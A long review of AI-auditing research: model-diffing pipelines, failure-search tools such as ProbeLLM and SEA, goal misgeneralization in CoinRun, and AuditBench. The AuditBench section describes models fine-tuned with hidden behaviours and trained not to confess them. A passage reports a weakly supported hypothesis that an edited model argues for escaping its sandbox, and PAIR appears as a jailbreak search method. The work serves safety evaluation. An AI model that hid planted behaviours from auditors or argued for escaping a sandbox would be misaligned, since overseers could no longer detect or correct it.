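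The summaries did much better than this rule on questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would agree to become less honest. But a few raw examples of each model's answers worked even better (90% against 74% on that topic), largely because models have characteristic phrases. When Yang and colleagues removed the distinctive wording, the summaries did best. A description can help identify a model even if it includes nothing about what the model does well or badly.

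### One hypothesis for each group of prompts

Neither tool was designed to control how many false differences it reports. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, puts more weight on statistical testing. Their pipeline first sorts prompts into groups with a similar subject, so that a hypothesis has to describe something that recurs across related prompts. The prompts come from three collections:

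- Persona has 135 categories of statements, such as statements that an agreeable person would make. The model has to say whether it would say them.
- BOLD has openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. The researchers sorted them into 50 groups.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, sorted into 15 groups.

Both models answer every prompt. For each group of prompts, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis of up to 100 words about how they differ. A smaller model, Qwen3-Next, acts as the verifier. It receives the hypothesis and a single answer to a held-out prompt, with no label showing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The AUC measures how well these ratings separate the two models' answers. A hypothesis counts as validated if it passes a significance test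 with the false-discovery rate controlled at 5%. GPT-5 then summarises the validated hypotheses into themes. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents.

To check whether the pipeline can find a known change, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person. They tried 36 personas, including a narcissist, a Hindu and a supporter of gun rights, four times each. The prompts came from the other 35 personas' categories, so no group of prompts was about the planted persona. Almost every group produced a validated hypothesis. The average AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups.

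On average, 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that named the persona, according to an LLM judge. On a sample, the judge agreed with one of the researchers 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. In one example, the copy with the Hindu persona responded to a statement about same-sex attraction by discussing the Vedas, and GPT-5 reported that the copy answered "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

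Recovery varied a lot between personas. The desire to influence the world turned up in 88% of groups. Opposition to LGBTQ rights turned up in only 10%, probably because Gemini was reluctant to express that view even when instructed to. Support for gun rights (46%) appeared mainly when the prompts touched on related subjects. Personas are also easy to detect because they affect most of what a model writes, whereas unplanned side effects are often subtler.

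### Three real changes

The researchers then audited three models that had been changed in more realistic ways: Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation), Llama 3 8B with ten facts changed (knowledge editing), and Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Change | Ratings per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
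|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

(The paper's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for distillation, but 25 hypotheses can't have passed on TruthfulQA when there were only 15.)

The counts are not directly comparable, because more ratings make smaller differences detectable. With $N$ ratings, split evenly between the models, the lowest AUC that is statistically significant is roughly

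$$\text{AUC}_{\min}\approx 0.5+\frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}},$$

where $z$ depends on how strict the threshold is. At the strictest threshold that could apply on Persona, this is 0.68 for 120 ratings and 0.60 for 400. Unlearning therefore had the most sensitive test and still produced nothing on Persona, which is fairly good evidence that it left the model's stated values and personality alone. The ten hypotheses on BOLD had an average AUC of 0.59, and few of them would have passed with the 120 ratings used for distillation.

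After distillation, the model reasoned step by step, stayed on topic and more often rejected harm and deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained extensively on human feedback. That is plausible, but the original model often went off topic or contradicted itself, so almost any training in answering questions might have produced some of the same improvement.

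The audit also found changes that a fixed test had missed. The usual way to score Persona compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" and "No". For narcissistic statements, distillation moved that score by only 0.04, but the written answers differed enough that the hypothesis about them had an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly agreed or disagreed and mixed in flattery and anecdotes, while the distilled model analysed the statement's terms and social consequences.

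Unlearning made the model's answers worse on subjects unrelated to Harry Potter. When completing sentences about religious groups or careers, the model more often left blanks, gave generic answers or got facts wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.64.

### From ten edited facts to Albania and the USSR

ROME is a knowledge-editing method that adjusts a model's weights to change its answer to one question, and it is supposed to do so without affecting the model's other answers. One of the ten edits changed the model's answer about where Abel Seyler died to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another changed its answer about where Mohammad Naseem died to Tajikistan. The edits themselves worked, raising accuracy on the ten new answers from 36% to 98%.

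But the edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about unrelated subjects. In a group of sentences about film and television actors, the original model listed the actors' roles, with some mistakes. The edited model often described them as political exiles, prisoners or assassination victims with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this difference had an AUC of 0.88 within the group and 0.56 in other groups, so the confusion was strong but mostly confined to actors. In other groups, the edited model made different errors, such as inventing human-rights awards.

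The researchers think that the edits affected more than the facts they targeted. ROME changes weights that the model also uses for other people and places, so an edit that makes the model answer "Tirana" for one man could also shift its answers about many others towards Albania. The match with the edited facts is hard to attribute to chance, and Tajikistan was once a Soviet republic. But no edit mentioned Belarus. Also, two of the ten new answers were American universities, yet the reported themes include no drift towards universities. Repeating the edits with Lima in place of Tirana would test this explanation directly. If it is right, some of the drift should move to Peru.

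A standard check would have given some warning, because accuracy on neighbouring facts averaged only 80% after the edits, but it would not have shown what the new mistakes were about.

Some hypotheses about the edited model sound alarming but have little evidence to support them. One is that the model more often describes a sandbox (a closed environment for testing an AI) as imprisonment and argues for escape. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58 within the category and 0.49 elsewhere, and the second figure is no better than guessing. A developer should probably look into the hypothesis, but could not use it to predict how the model would answer other prompts.

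### Why a validated hypothesis can contain false clauses

GPT-5's hypotheses often combine several differences, and the verifier tests them all at once. Suppose a hypothesis states that the new model "reasons step by step and is more willing to deceive". If step-by-step reasoning appears in 80% of the new model's answers and 20% of the old model's, a verifier that pays attention only to the reasoning gets an AUC of

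$$\frac{1+(0.8-0.2)}{2}=0.8.$$

The clause about deception could be false and the hypothesis would still pass easily, especially if few of the prompts give either model an occasion to deceive. Validation means that the description as a whole helps to tell the two models apart. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that it does not make every clause accurate.

Their results show signs of this problem. When they shortened the narcissism hypothesis by hand and tested it again, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the verifier had been using details that the short version left out. In the persona experiment, hypotheses that didn't name the planted persona still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. A developer who wants to rely on one clause should test that clause alone on new answers. Such testing is even more important for the themes in the final summary, because the pipeline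 doesn't test them at all.

The number of validated hypotheses also depends on the verifier. Replacing Qwen3-Next with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowered the average per prompt collection from 29 to 14 for knowledge editing but left it at about 53 for distillation.

### Comparing a model with itself

The most direct test for false alarms is to give a tool two copies of the same model. Neither the paper by Pope and colleagues nor its appendix reports this test. If no hypothesis in a run is true, false-discovery-rate control at 5% should accept any of them in at most one run in 20, provided its statistical assumptions hold. The closest evidence is the audit of the unlearned model on Persona, where none of the 135 hypotheses passed in any of three runs. That is reassuring, but a control with identical models would have been simple to run and easier to interpret.

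Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tests an agent that looks for differences between two models. The agent writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten turns. It is told to assume that the models are identical unless the evidence is strong. As a control, the agent was also run on identical models, where it reported few false differences, though not zero. The agent judges its own evidence, and the researchers expect that a separate validation agent would reduce these errors further.

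### Counting concepts with a sparse autoencoder

All of these tools rely on a language model to find differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) instead starts from a long list of concepts and counts how often each appears in the two models' answers.

They pass every answer through a "reader", Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't have to be either of the audited models. As it reads, the reader represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers $x$. A single number in $x$ rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that ConceptScope applies to images, rewrites $x$ as a much longer vector $a$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

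$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The $W$s and $b$s are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The network is trained to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping almost all entries of $a$ at zero. Because only a few entries are nonzero for each token, individual entries tend to specialise in a recognisable concept, such as dogs. A language model names each entry, or feature, from ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

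Jiang and colleagues use an autoencoder with 65,536 features, most of them already labelled. For each feature, they calculate the share of each model's answers in which it is active, then subtract one share from the other. They give the features with the largest differences to a language model, which writes hypotheses about how the two models differ. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the prompt 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

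Jiang and colleagues report that this method found larger differences than two methods based only on language models, which cost two to eight times as much. The method is cheaper partly because the reader needs to process a model's answers only once, however many other models the developer compares it with.

### Accuracy and frequency

In early 2026, researchers compared this method with an improved version of VibeCheck. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and Gemini turns each group into a hypothesis. Both methods used the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

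The researchers scored each hypothesis with two numbers. An LLM judge looks at a pair of answers and decides which one shows the described behaviour more, or that neither does. If $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis, $n_-$ the number in which it picks the other model, and $n$ the total, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}.$$

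Frequency is how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which it comes from the expected model. If it comes from the other model half the time, the hypothesis has an accuracy of 50%.

The need for both numbers is clearest in the comparison of a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned to give harmful advice. These are three of the hypotheses from the language-model method:

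| The fine-tuned model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 3.4 points |
| gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73.0 points |
| makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 16.7 points |

The net difference is $(n_+-n_-)/n$, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A tool that ranked hypotheses by net difference would put answer length far above harmful advice, even though harmful advice is the failure that researchers had planted and the one a developer would most want to know about. Harmful advice has a low frequency partly because the prompts are ordinary conversations, most of which give a model little opportunity to offer it. The frequency could be much higher on a set of medical or financial questions.

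The two methods did about equally well overall, but they described behaviour at different levels. For two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the language-model method reported that the preview version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables in Markdown. Both descriptions are correct. The first is easier to understand, but it is easier to count characters than tables.

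The researchers also checked this finding manually. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical formulas in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. These counts are stronger evidence than the judge's accuracy score because they don't depend on a language model's judgment. The finding is precise and verified, but all three language models that rated the hypotheses for interest gave it the lowest score, 1 out of 5. The Gemini comparison was also the hardest. The language-model method averaged 63% accuracy and the autoencoder method 72%, whereas both averaged above 87% on the fine-tuned models.

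### The planted assumption that both methods missed

The third comparison used a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but this was only a side effect of the training.

The fine-tuning had worked, because the model assumed a female user when the prompt was "What should I wear to a wedding?" But few of the 1,000 prompts were like that, and a language model rated only 57 of them as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The researchers generated 200 new answers to each of those 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The researchers then searched almost 20,000 WildChat prompts for the 513 most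 suitable ones and got the same result.

The judge was unreliable on this subject too. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. Even a perfect judge would have found little difference, because the two models behaved almost identically on these prompts.

Google DeepMind's agent writes its own prompts, so it could have asked about wedding clothes, but it also missed the assumption when tested on the same Gemma model. It reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, and the differences the researchers checked seemed to be true. The researchers attribute the miss to the test model, whose training had changed many other things that were easier to notice. A developer whose model had picked up the same assumption by accident could still miss it,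 since the report would look complete.

The agent did better when researchers planted a rule with a definite trigger. One model replied in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words, and the agent reported that it did so for prompts under about 175 characters, which is nearly the same rule. In general, though, the agent was better at finding a behaviour than at finding what triggered it. Another model changed its usual indentation of Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent reported the change in indentation without mentioning the trigger. A developer who tested that description on ordinary programming questions would find no difference and might wrongly dismiss it.

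Comparing two models did help with subtle changes like this one. An agent that could question only the changed model nearly always did worse, because the model's answers didn't show which habits were new. In the animal and indentation test, for example, the agent reported that the model calls all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby".

When comparing ordinary model releases, the agent found differences that would be hard to anticipate when writing a list of tests. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of short stories "Elias Thorne", and Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons. The helpline additions could matter to a developer, and both differences are easy to check by repeating the prompts.

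### Evidence beyond the answers

A change that rarely appears in a model's answers may still be detectable in its next-token scores. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, including tokens that neither model writes. It ranks tokens by how often their scores are among those that change most. These shifts can point to the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. For instance, if the Gemma model had raised the scores of words like "dress" in conversations unrelated to weddings, this method might detect the change.

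*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning as it reads the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's vectors as it writes makes it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data. The result applies to fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and the training behind a new release is usually much broader.

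Token scores don't always lead to a useful description. In the comparison of the two Gemini releases, researchers also looked for places where the models' next-token predictions disagreed most, then had both models continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. These methods also need more access than a chat window provides. A developer comparing two versions of its own model has that access, but an outside auditor often sees only the answers.

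## Searching one language model for its failures: ProbeLLM

Tools that compare two language models use one as the standard for the other. A tool that audits a single model needs another way to tell when an answer is wrong. In *PROBELLM*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use questions with checkable answers. Their system writes new questions, records the ones the audited model gets wrong, and describes what groups of these failures have in common.

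### From wrong answers to a failure mode

Huang and colleagues define a failure case as a single question that the model answers incorrectly, and a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a shared cause. In one of their examples, a model had to design a database for a public library that would prevent inconsistent updates. It created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so anyone correcting an author's name would have to correct it in both tables.

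Suppose the same model also stores the customer's address in every order when it designs a database for a shop, and the teacher's phone number in every course when it designs one for a school. A list of wrong answers would have three entries, one each for the library, the shop and the school. The failure mode they share is that the model stores the same fact in more than one table, even when the task is to avoid this. From this, a developer can predict that the model will make the same mistake with a hospital, and test the prediction.

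### How ProbeLLM divides its budget

ProbeLLM starts from questions in an existing benchmark and writes each new question in one of two ways. In a "Macro" step, a language model reads representative examples of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. A "Micro" step changes a detail in an earlier question, such as a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs.

ProbeLLM chooses between them with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more of its budget on branches that have paid off. Let $N(v)$ be the number of questions tried so far under option $v$, $E(v)$ the number of those that the audited model got wrong, and $N$ the total for all the options. ProbeLLM picks the option with the highest value of

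$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(v)}}.$$

The first term favours options that have produced many failures, and the second favours options that ProbeLLM has rarely tried. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

For example, suppose after 40 questions, Micro has produced 15 failures in 30 attempts and Macro 4 in 10. With $\beta=0.5$, Micro scores 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 and Macro scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, so ProbeLLM asks a question on a new topic even though Micro has the higher failure rate. If the model answers that question correctly, Macro's score drops to 0.65 and ProbeLLM uses Micro for the next question. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to decide which earlier question to build on.

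### Grouping the failures

After the search, GPT-5.2 writes a short account of what went wrong in each failure. An embedding model turns the question and this account into a single vector, so failures with similar mistakes can be close together even if their topics differ. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves the remaining failures unassigned.

To describe a group, a language model reads a few typical failures and a few from the group's edge. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the audited model answered correctly. These pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad. For example, if the audited model makes mistakes when rotating the bits of 32-bit numbers but handles 8-bit numbers correctly, the description shouldn't cover bit rotation in general.

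### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, taking starting questions from five benchmarks and running 100 search steps per benchmark. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of wrong answers ranged from 37% for GPT-oss-20b to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 got 75% wrong and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 29% wrong.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the audited model. AutoDetect derives new test topics from earlier failures. PAIR was designed to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training, so they treat it as a reference point and not a direct competitor.

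| Method | Wrong answers, average of five benchmarks | Failures that fit no group |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 41% | 77% |
| AutoDetect | 50% | 61% |
| ProbeLLM | 80% | 37% |

ProbeLLM did best on both measures, but more than a third of the failures it found still belonged to no group. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was about half.

ProbeLLM's failures also formed more groups than the failures on the original benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 benchmark failures formed 4 groups, while about the same number from ProbeLLM formed 19. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a finer and more diverse picture of the model's weaknesses. Some of the difference may come from the Micro steps, because close variations of one question naturally form a small, tight group. By the researchers' definition, a failure mode should describe how the model fails, but one group for GPT-5.2, "Hyperfine Splitting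 in EPR Spectroscopy", names only a topic in physical chemistry.

The appendix's proof that Micro steps can confirm a failure mode shows only that enough of them will probably find another failure. If the model fails each nearby question with a probability of at least $p$, then $n$ independent variations produce at least one more failure with a probability of at least $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.1$ and $n=20$, this bound is 88%. A model that answers 90% of nearby questions correctly would therefore probably fail at least once more, so a second failure is poor evidence of a consistent weakness.

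ProbeLLM doesn't test its finished descriptions on new questions either. Five annotators rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the failures in the group, which is evidence that they summarize those failures well but not that they predict new ones.

### Searching Wikipedia and writing new tasks

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) built SEA (stochastic error ascent) to search 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for gaps in a model's factual knowledge. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about 40 randomly chosen paragraphs and rephrases them, so that an error caused by one wording doesn't count as a gap. If the audited model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, SEA looks for similar paragraphs and repeats the process with them. It drops starting points that lead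 to few further errors. In tests on four models, the error rate rose over successive steps, but barely changed when SEA chose paragraphs at random.

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), which has a language model invent tasks without consulting an outside source. However, the researchers counted failed tasks for ACD and, for SEA, paragraphs on which the model failed most questions. Each of the seven models had 3 to 13 failed tasks and 203 to 335 such paragraphs. The figure of 40.7 is also an average of the seven models' ratios, including 82 for GPT-4o. Dividing SEA's total by ACD's gives about 32. A comparison with AutoBencher, another tool that writes questions from Wikipedia, is more informative because it uses equal numbers of questions. The models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's.

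SEA is better at finding errors than at describing them. A language model summarised the error patterns in phrases such as "Issues in Pattern Recognition" and "Over-reliance on Assumptions and Generalizations", which are too vague to test.

The method in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) produces more specific descriptions. It starts with a model's right and wrong answers on an existing test. A second model reads these answers and the audited model's step-by-step reasoning, suggests a weakness and writes a new question to exploit it. The method keeps varied questions that the audited model gets wrong, then groups them into "tasks", short descriptions of the kind of question that causes trouble. Brown and colleagues found hundreds of these tasks. In forecasting, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing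 too closely to progress towards artificial general intelligence.

Like Bias-to-Text's keyword extraction, the grouping step uses only failures, so it can pick up features that are just as common in questions the model answers correctly. The tasks for legal reasoning include "uses passive voice for neutrality" and "uses precise legal definitions", which would fit most merger agreements. Questions written to make a strong model fail usually made weaker ones fail too, so some tasks may describe what makes a question hard in general.

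### Confirming that an error is real

When a tool writes its own questions, an apparent failure may be due to a wrong reference answer. ProbeLLM reduces this risk by letting the question-writing model search the web and run Python code. GPT-5.2 then judges the audited model's answer against the reference answer. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with all of GPT-5.2's judgements and considered 93.6% of the reference answers correct.

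The remaining 6.4% matter more for stronger models, which have fewer real failures. If that rate holds for all questions and every faulty reference produces an apparent failure, about 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's recorded failures would be false, compared with about 22% of GPT-5.2's.

SEA takes its answers from Wikipedia. Five college-level students checked 1,000 questions and found the correct answer in the source paragraph every time. This is strong evidence that the answers match Wikipedia, but it doesn't establish that every question makes sense without the paragraph. For example, a question about "the attendance at the match" could pass the check even though nobody could answer it without knowing which match it meant.

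In task elicitation, other language models check the questions, and the one judging legal questions may accept a question with "minor factual errors". One example in the paper's appendix asks how accurate a company's statements must be under a merger agreement. The answer key gives "accurate in all respects, without regard to any exceptions", but the agreement makes an exception for inaccuracies that don't seriously affect the company. So the answer key appears to be wrong, and a model that read the agreement correctly would be marked as failing.

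Brown and colleagues' forecasting test avoids this problem because it needs no answer key. For any events $A$ and $B$, the probabilities must satisfy

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B).$$

If a model gives $A$ a 50% chance, and $B$ a 40% chance if $A$ happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong, whatever happens.

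### What people contributed in AdaTest++

Before these automated searches, people often guided the audit themselves. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, gave six technology workers half an hour each to audit a model with a tool called AdaTest++. Three audited a commercial classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three audited a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. When a participant described what to look for, a language model in the tool suggested test cases. Together, they found failures on 26 topics.

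The language model wrote most of the failing tests, about 80% for the classifier and 64% for the bot, but the participants guided much of the testing. One noticed a child's maths textbook nearby and tried simple arithmetic, which became a productive topic. Another suspected that the classifier read negativity into any explanation of a stigmatised situation, and applied this idea to other subjects. Participants also sorted failures into groups such as "model repeats the question", and decided whether an answer was wrong. They could mark a case "not sure", which was useful for questions like whether iPhones are better than Android phones.

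Participants also made errors of their own. Two who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the tests it passed. Another, looking for bias against Mormons, requested only biased sentences and didn't check how the classifier handled neutral ones. ProbeLLM automates the grouping that participants did by hand. It also pairs questions the model answered incorrectly with ones it answered correctly, which supplies some of the counterexamples participants neglected.

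### Starting from a named behaviour: BLOOM-WILT

BLOOM-WILT, released in August 2026, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as "validates a user's false or conspiratorial beliefs". It extends BLOOM, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which a language model generates realistic situations, plays the user in conversations with the audited model, and scores how strongly the behaviour appears. BLOOM-WILT adds a search that learns from earlier conversations and steers the audited model towards the behaviour, while favouring replies that are plausible under the unmodified model. It drew out the behaviour more strongly than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours.

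BLOOM-WILT searches for evidence of a behaviour that the user already suspects. A developer who worries that a model encourages delusions can use it to get conversations to study or to use in training. But it would not have discovered that a model with ten edited facts keeps bringing up Albania unless someone had thought to check for that. ProbeLLM and task elicitation can point to weaknesses that nobody has named in advance, though both need some standard for a wrong answer. Investigator agents that look for undisclosed behaviours have to work out what to suspect and then find evidence for it.

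An example from BLOOM-WILT is also weak evidence that the model behaves this way in ordinary use. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless habit of bringing up goblins, which ChatGPT had picked up in training. BLOOM-WILT got Llama 3.2 3B to compare the browning of food to life in a goblin tribe, and the reply received the highest possible score. The unmodified Llama gave the words in this reply an average probability of 74%, but the average can be high even if a few word choices are unlikely, because the words after each one follow naturally from it. Five choices with a probability of 5% each have a joint probability of about 3 in 10 million.

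### How often users would meet the failure

A search that concentrates on failures doesn't measure how common they are. How often users meet a failure depends on how many of their requests fall within the description and how often the model fails on those requests:

$$\text{failures per request}=\text{share of requests covered}\times\text{failure rate on those requests}.$$

Suppose a model fails 80% of questions about 32-bit arithmetic, but only one request in 100,000 involves such a question. Users would see this failure 8 times in a million requests. If the same model fails 5% of requests to summarise an email, and these make up a tenth of all requests, users would see that failure 5,000 times in a million. ProbeLLM could easily report the arithmetic failure and miss the more frequent one. The failure rate it measures for arithmetic could also be higher than the model's rate on typical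 arithmetic questions, because the Micro steps stay close to questions the model has already failed.

Rare failures can still matter when a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each request in a small test is to produce a harmful output, then use the ten riskiest to predict the risk in a much larger set. If request $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

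$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each request, the chance that it occurs at least once in a million requests is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on misuse.

These forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. Questions from ProbeLLM, SEA or task elicitation don't, because each search selects them for difficulty. A developer could instead draw a random sample of real requests, pick out those that fit a failure description, and measure how often the model fails on them. This would also test the description on questions the search didn't choose.

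## Looking for hidden behaviours and unintended goals: AuditBench

ProbeLLM can detect a failure because its questions have correct answers. But some models answer correctly while anyone is checking, even though they have learned a different goal from the one their developers intended. Anthropic describes such models as "right for the wrong reasons". Investigator agents are language models that try to find these problems by conversing with an audited model, choosing their own tests and reporting what they suspect. AuditBench measures how often they succeed on models with a known hidden behaviour.

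### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently in the new environment and, for example, runs into obstacles.

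Their main example is CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

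A tool like Bias-to-Text, which captions errors, could not have found this problem during training. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same actions and the same reward in every training level, so the wrong goal caused no errors. The agent failed only when it died or got stuck, and captions of those runs would have mentioned enemies and obstacles.

More training runs would not have helped either. Langosco and colleagues treat each possible goal as a hypothesis and update its probability after watching the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. For the two goals here, the odds after one level are

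$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{end}\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{coin})}{P(\tau\mid\text{end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}.$$

In a training level, both goals make the same path about equally likely. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay where they were even after a million levels.

Levels with a randomly placed coin provide evidence about an agent's goal, but it is easy to misread because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of such levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would get it 95% of the time, and one that only heads for the end would get it 55% of the time. Each coin the agent collects then raises the odds that it seeks the coin by a factor of only 1.7 (0.95/0.55), while each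 coin it misses lowers them by a factor of 9 (0.45/0.05).

The missed coins don't show whether the agent's goal is to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which is evidence that its goal is to move right.

The failure was easy to prevent, but only for a developer who knew which detail of the training levels to vary. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

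### Fifty-six models with one hidden behaviour each

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

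The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the fictional assistant had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when prompted about it, which made them too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected these confessions, had another language model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten replies using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses the rewritten replies as examples to imitate, while a stricter method, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. In the first version of the benchmark, KTO reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% for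 models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions.

### The investigator agent and its tools

The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the audited model over several turns and change the model's general instructions. Its own instructions recommend controlled comparisons of a suspected trigger, a close alternative and a neutral prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its suspicions to at most ten guesses. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The agent audits every model 16 times with each set of tools, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

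One of the tools is a set of reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent released by Anthropic in 2025. Petri starts from a "seed", a short instruction about what to explore. It then plays the user, simulates any tools the audited model might call, and scores and summarises the conversation. AuditBench ran Petri with 106 standard seeds, three times on each model, and gave the investigator agent summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

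Other tools elicit text that the audited model would not normally write as an assistant, for example by having it continue a plain document. Training against confessions may have less effect on such text. The agent can use these tools one prompt at a time, or have a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts at once. Another group of tools reads or alters the audited model's internal activity.

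| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Elicitation tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Elicitation tools with automated prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

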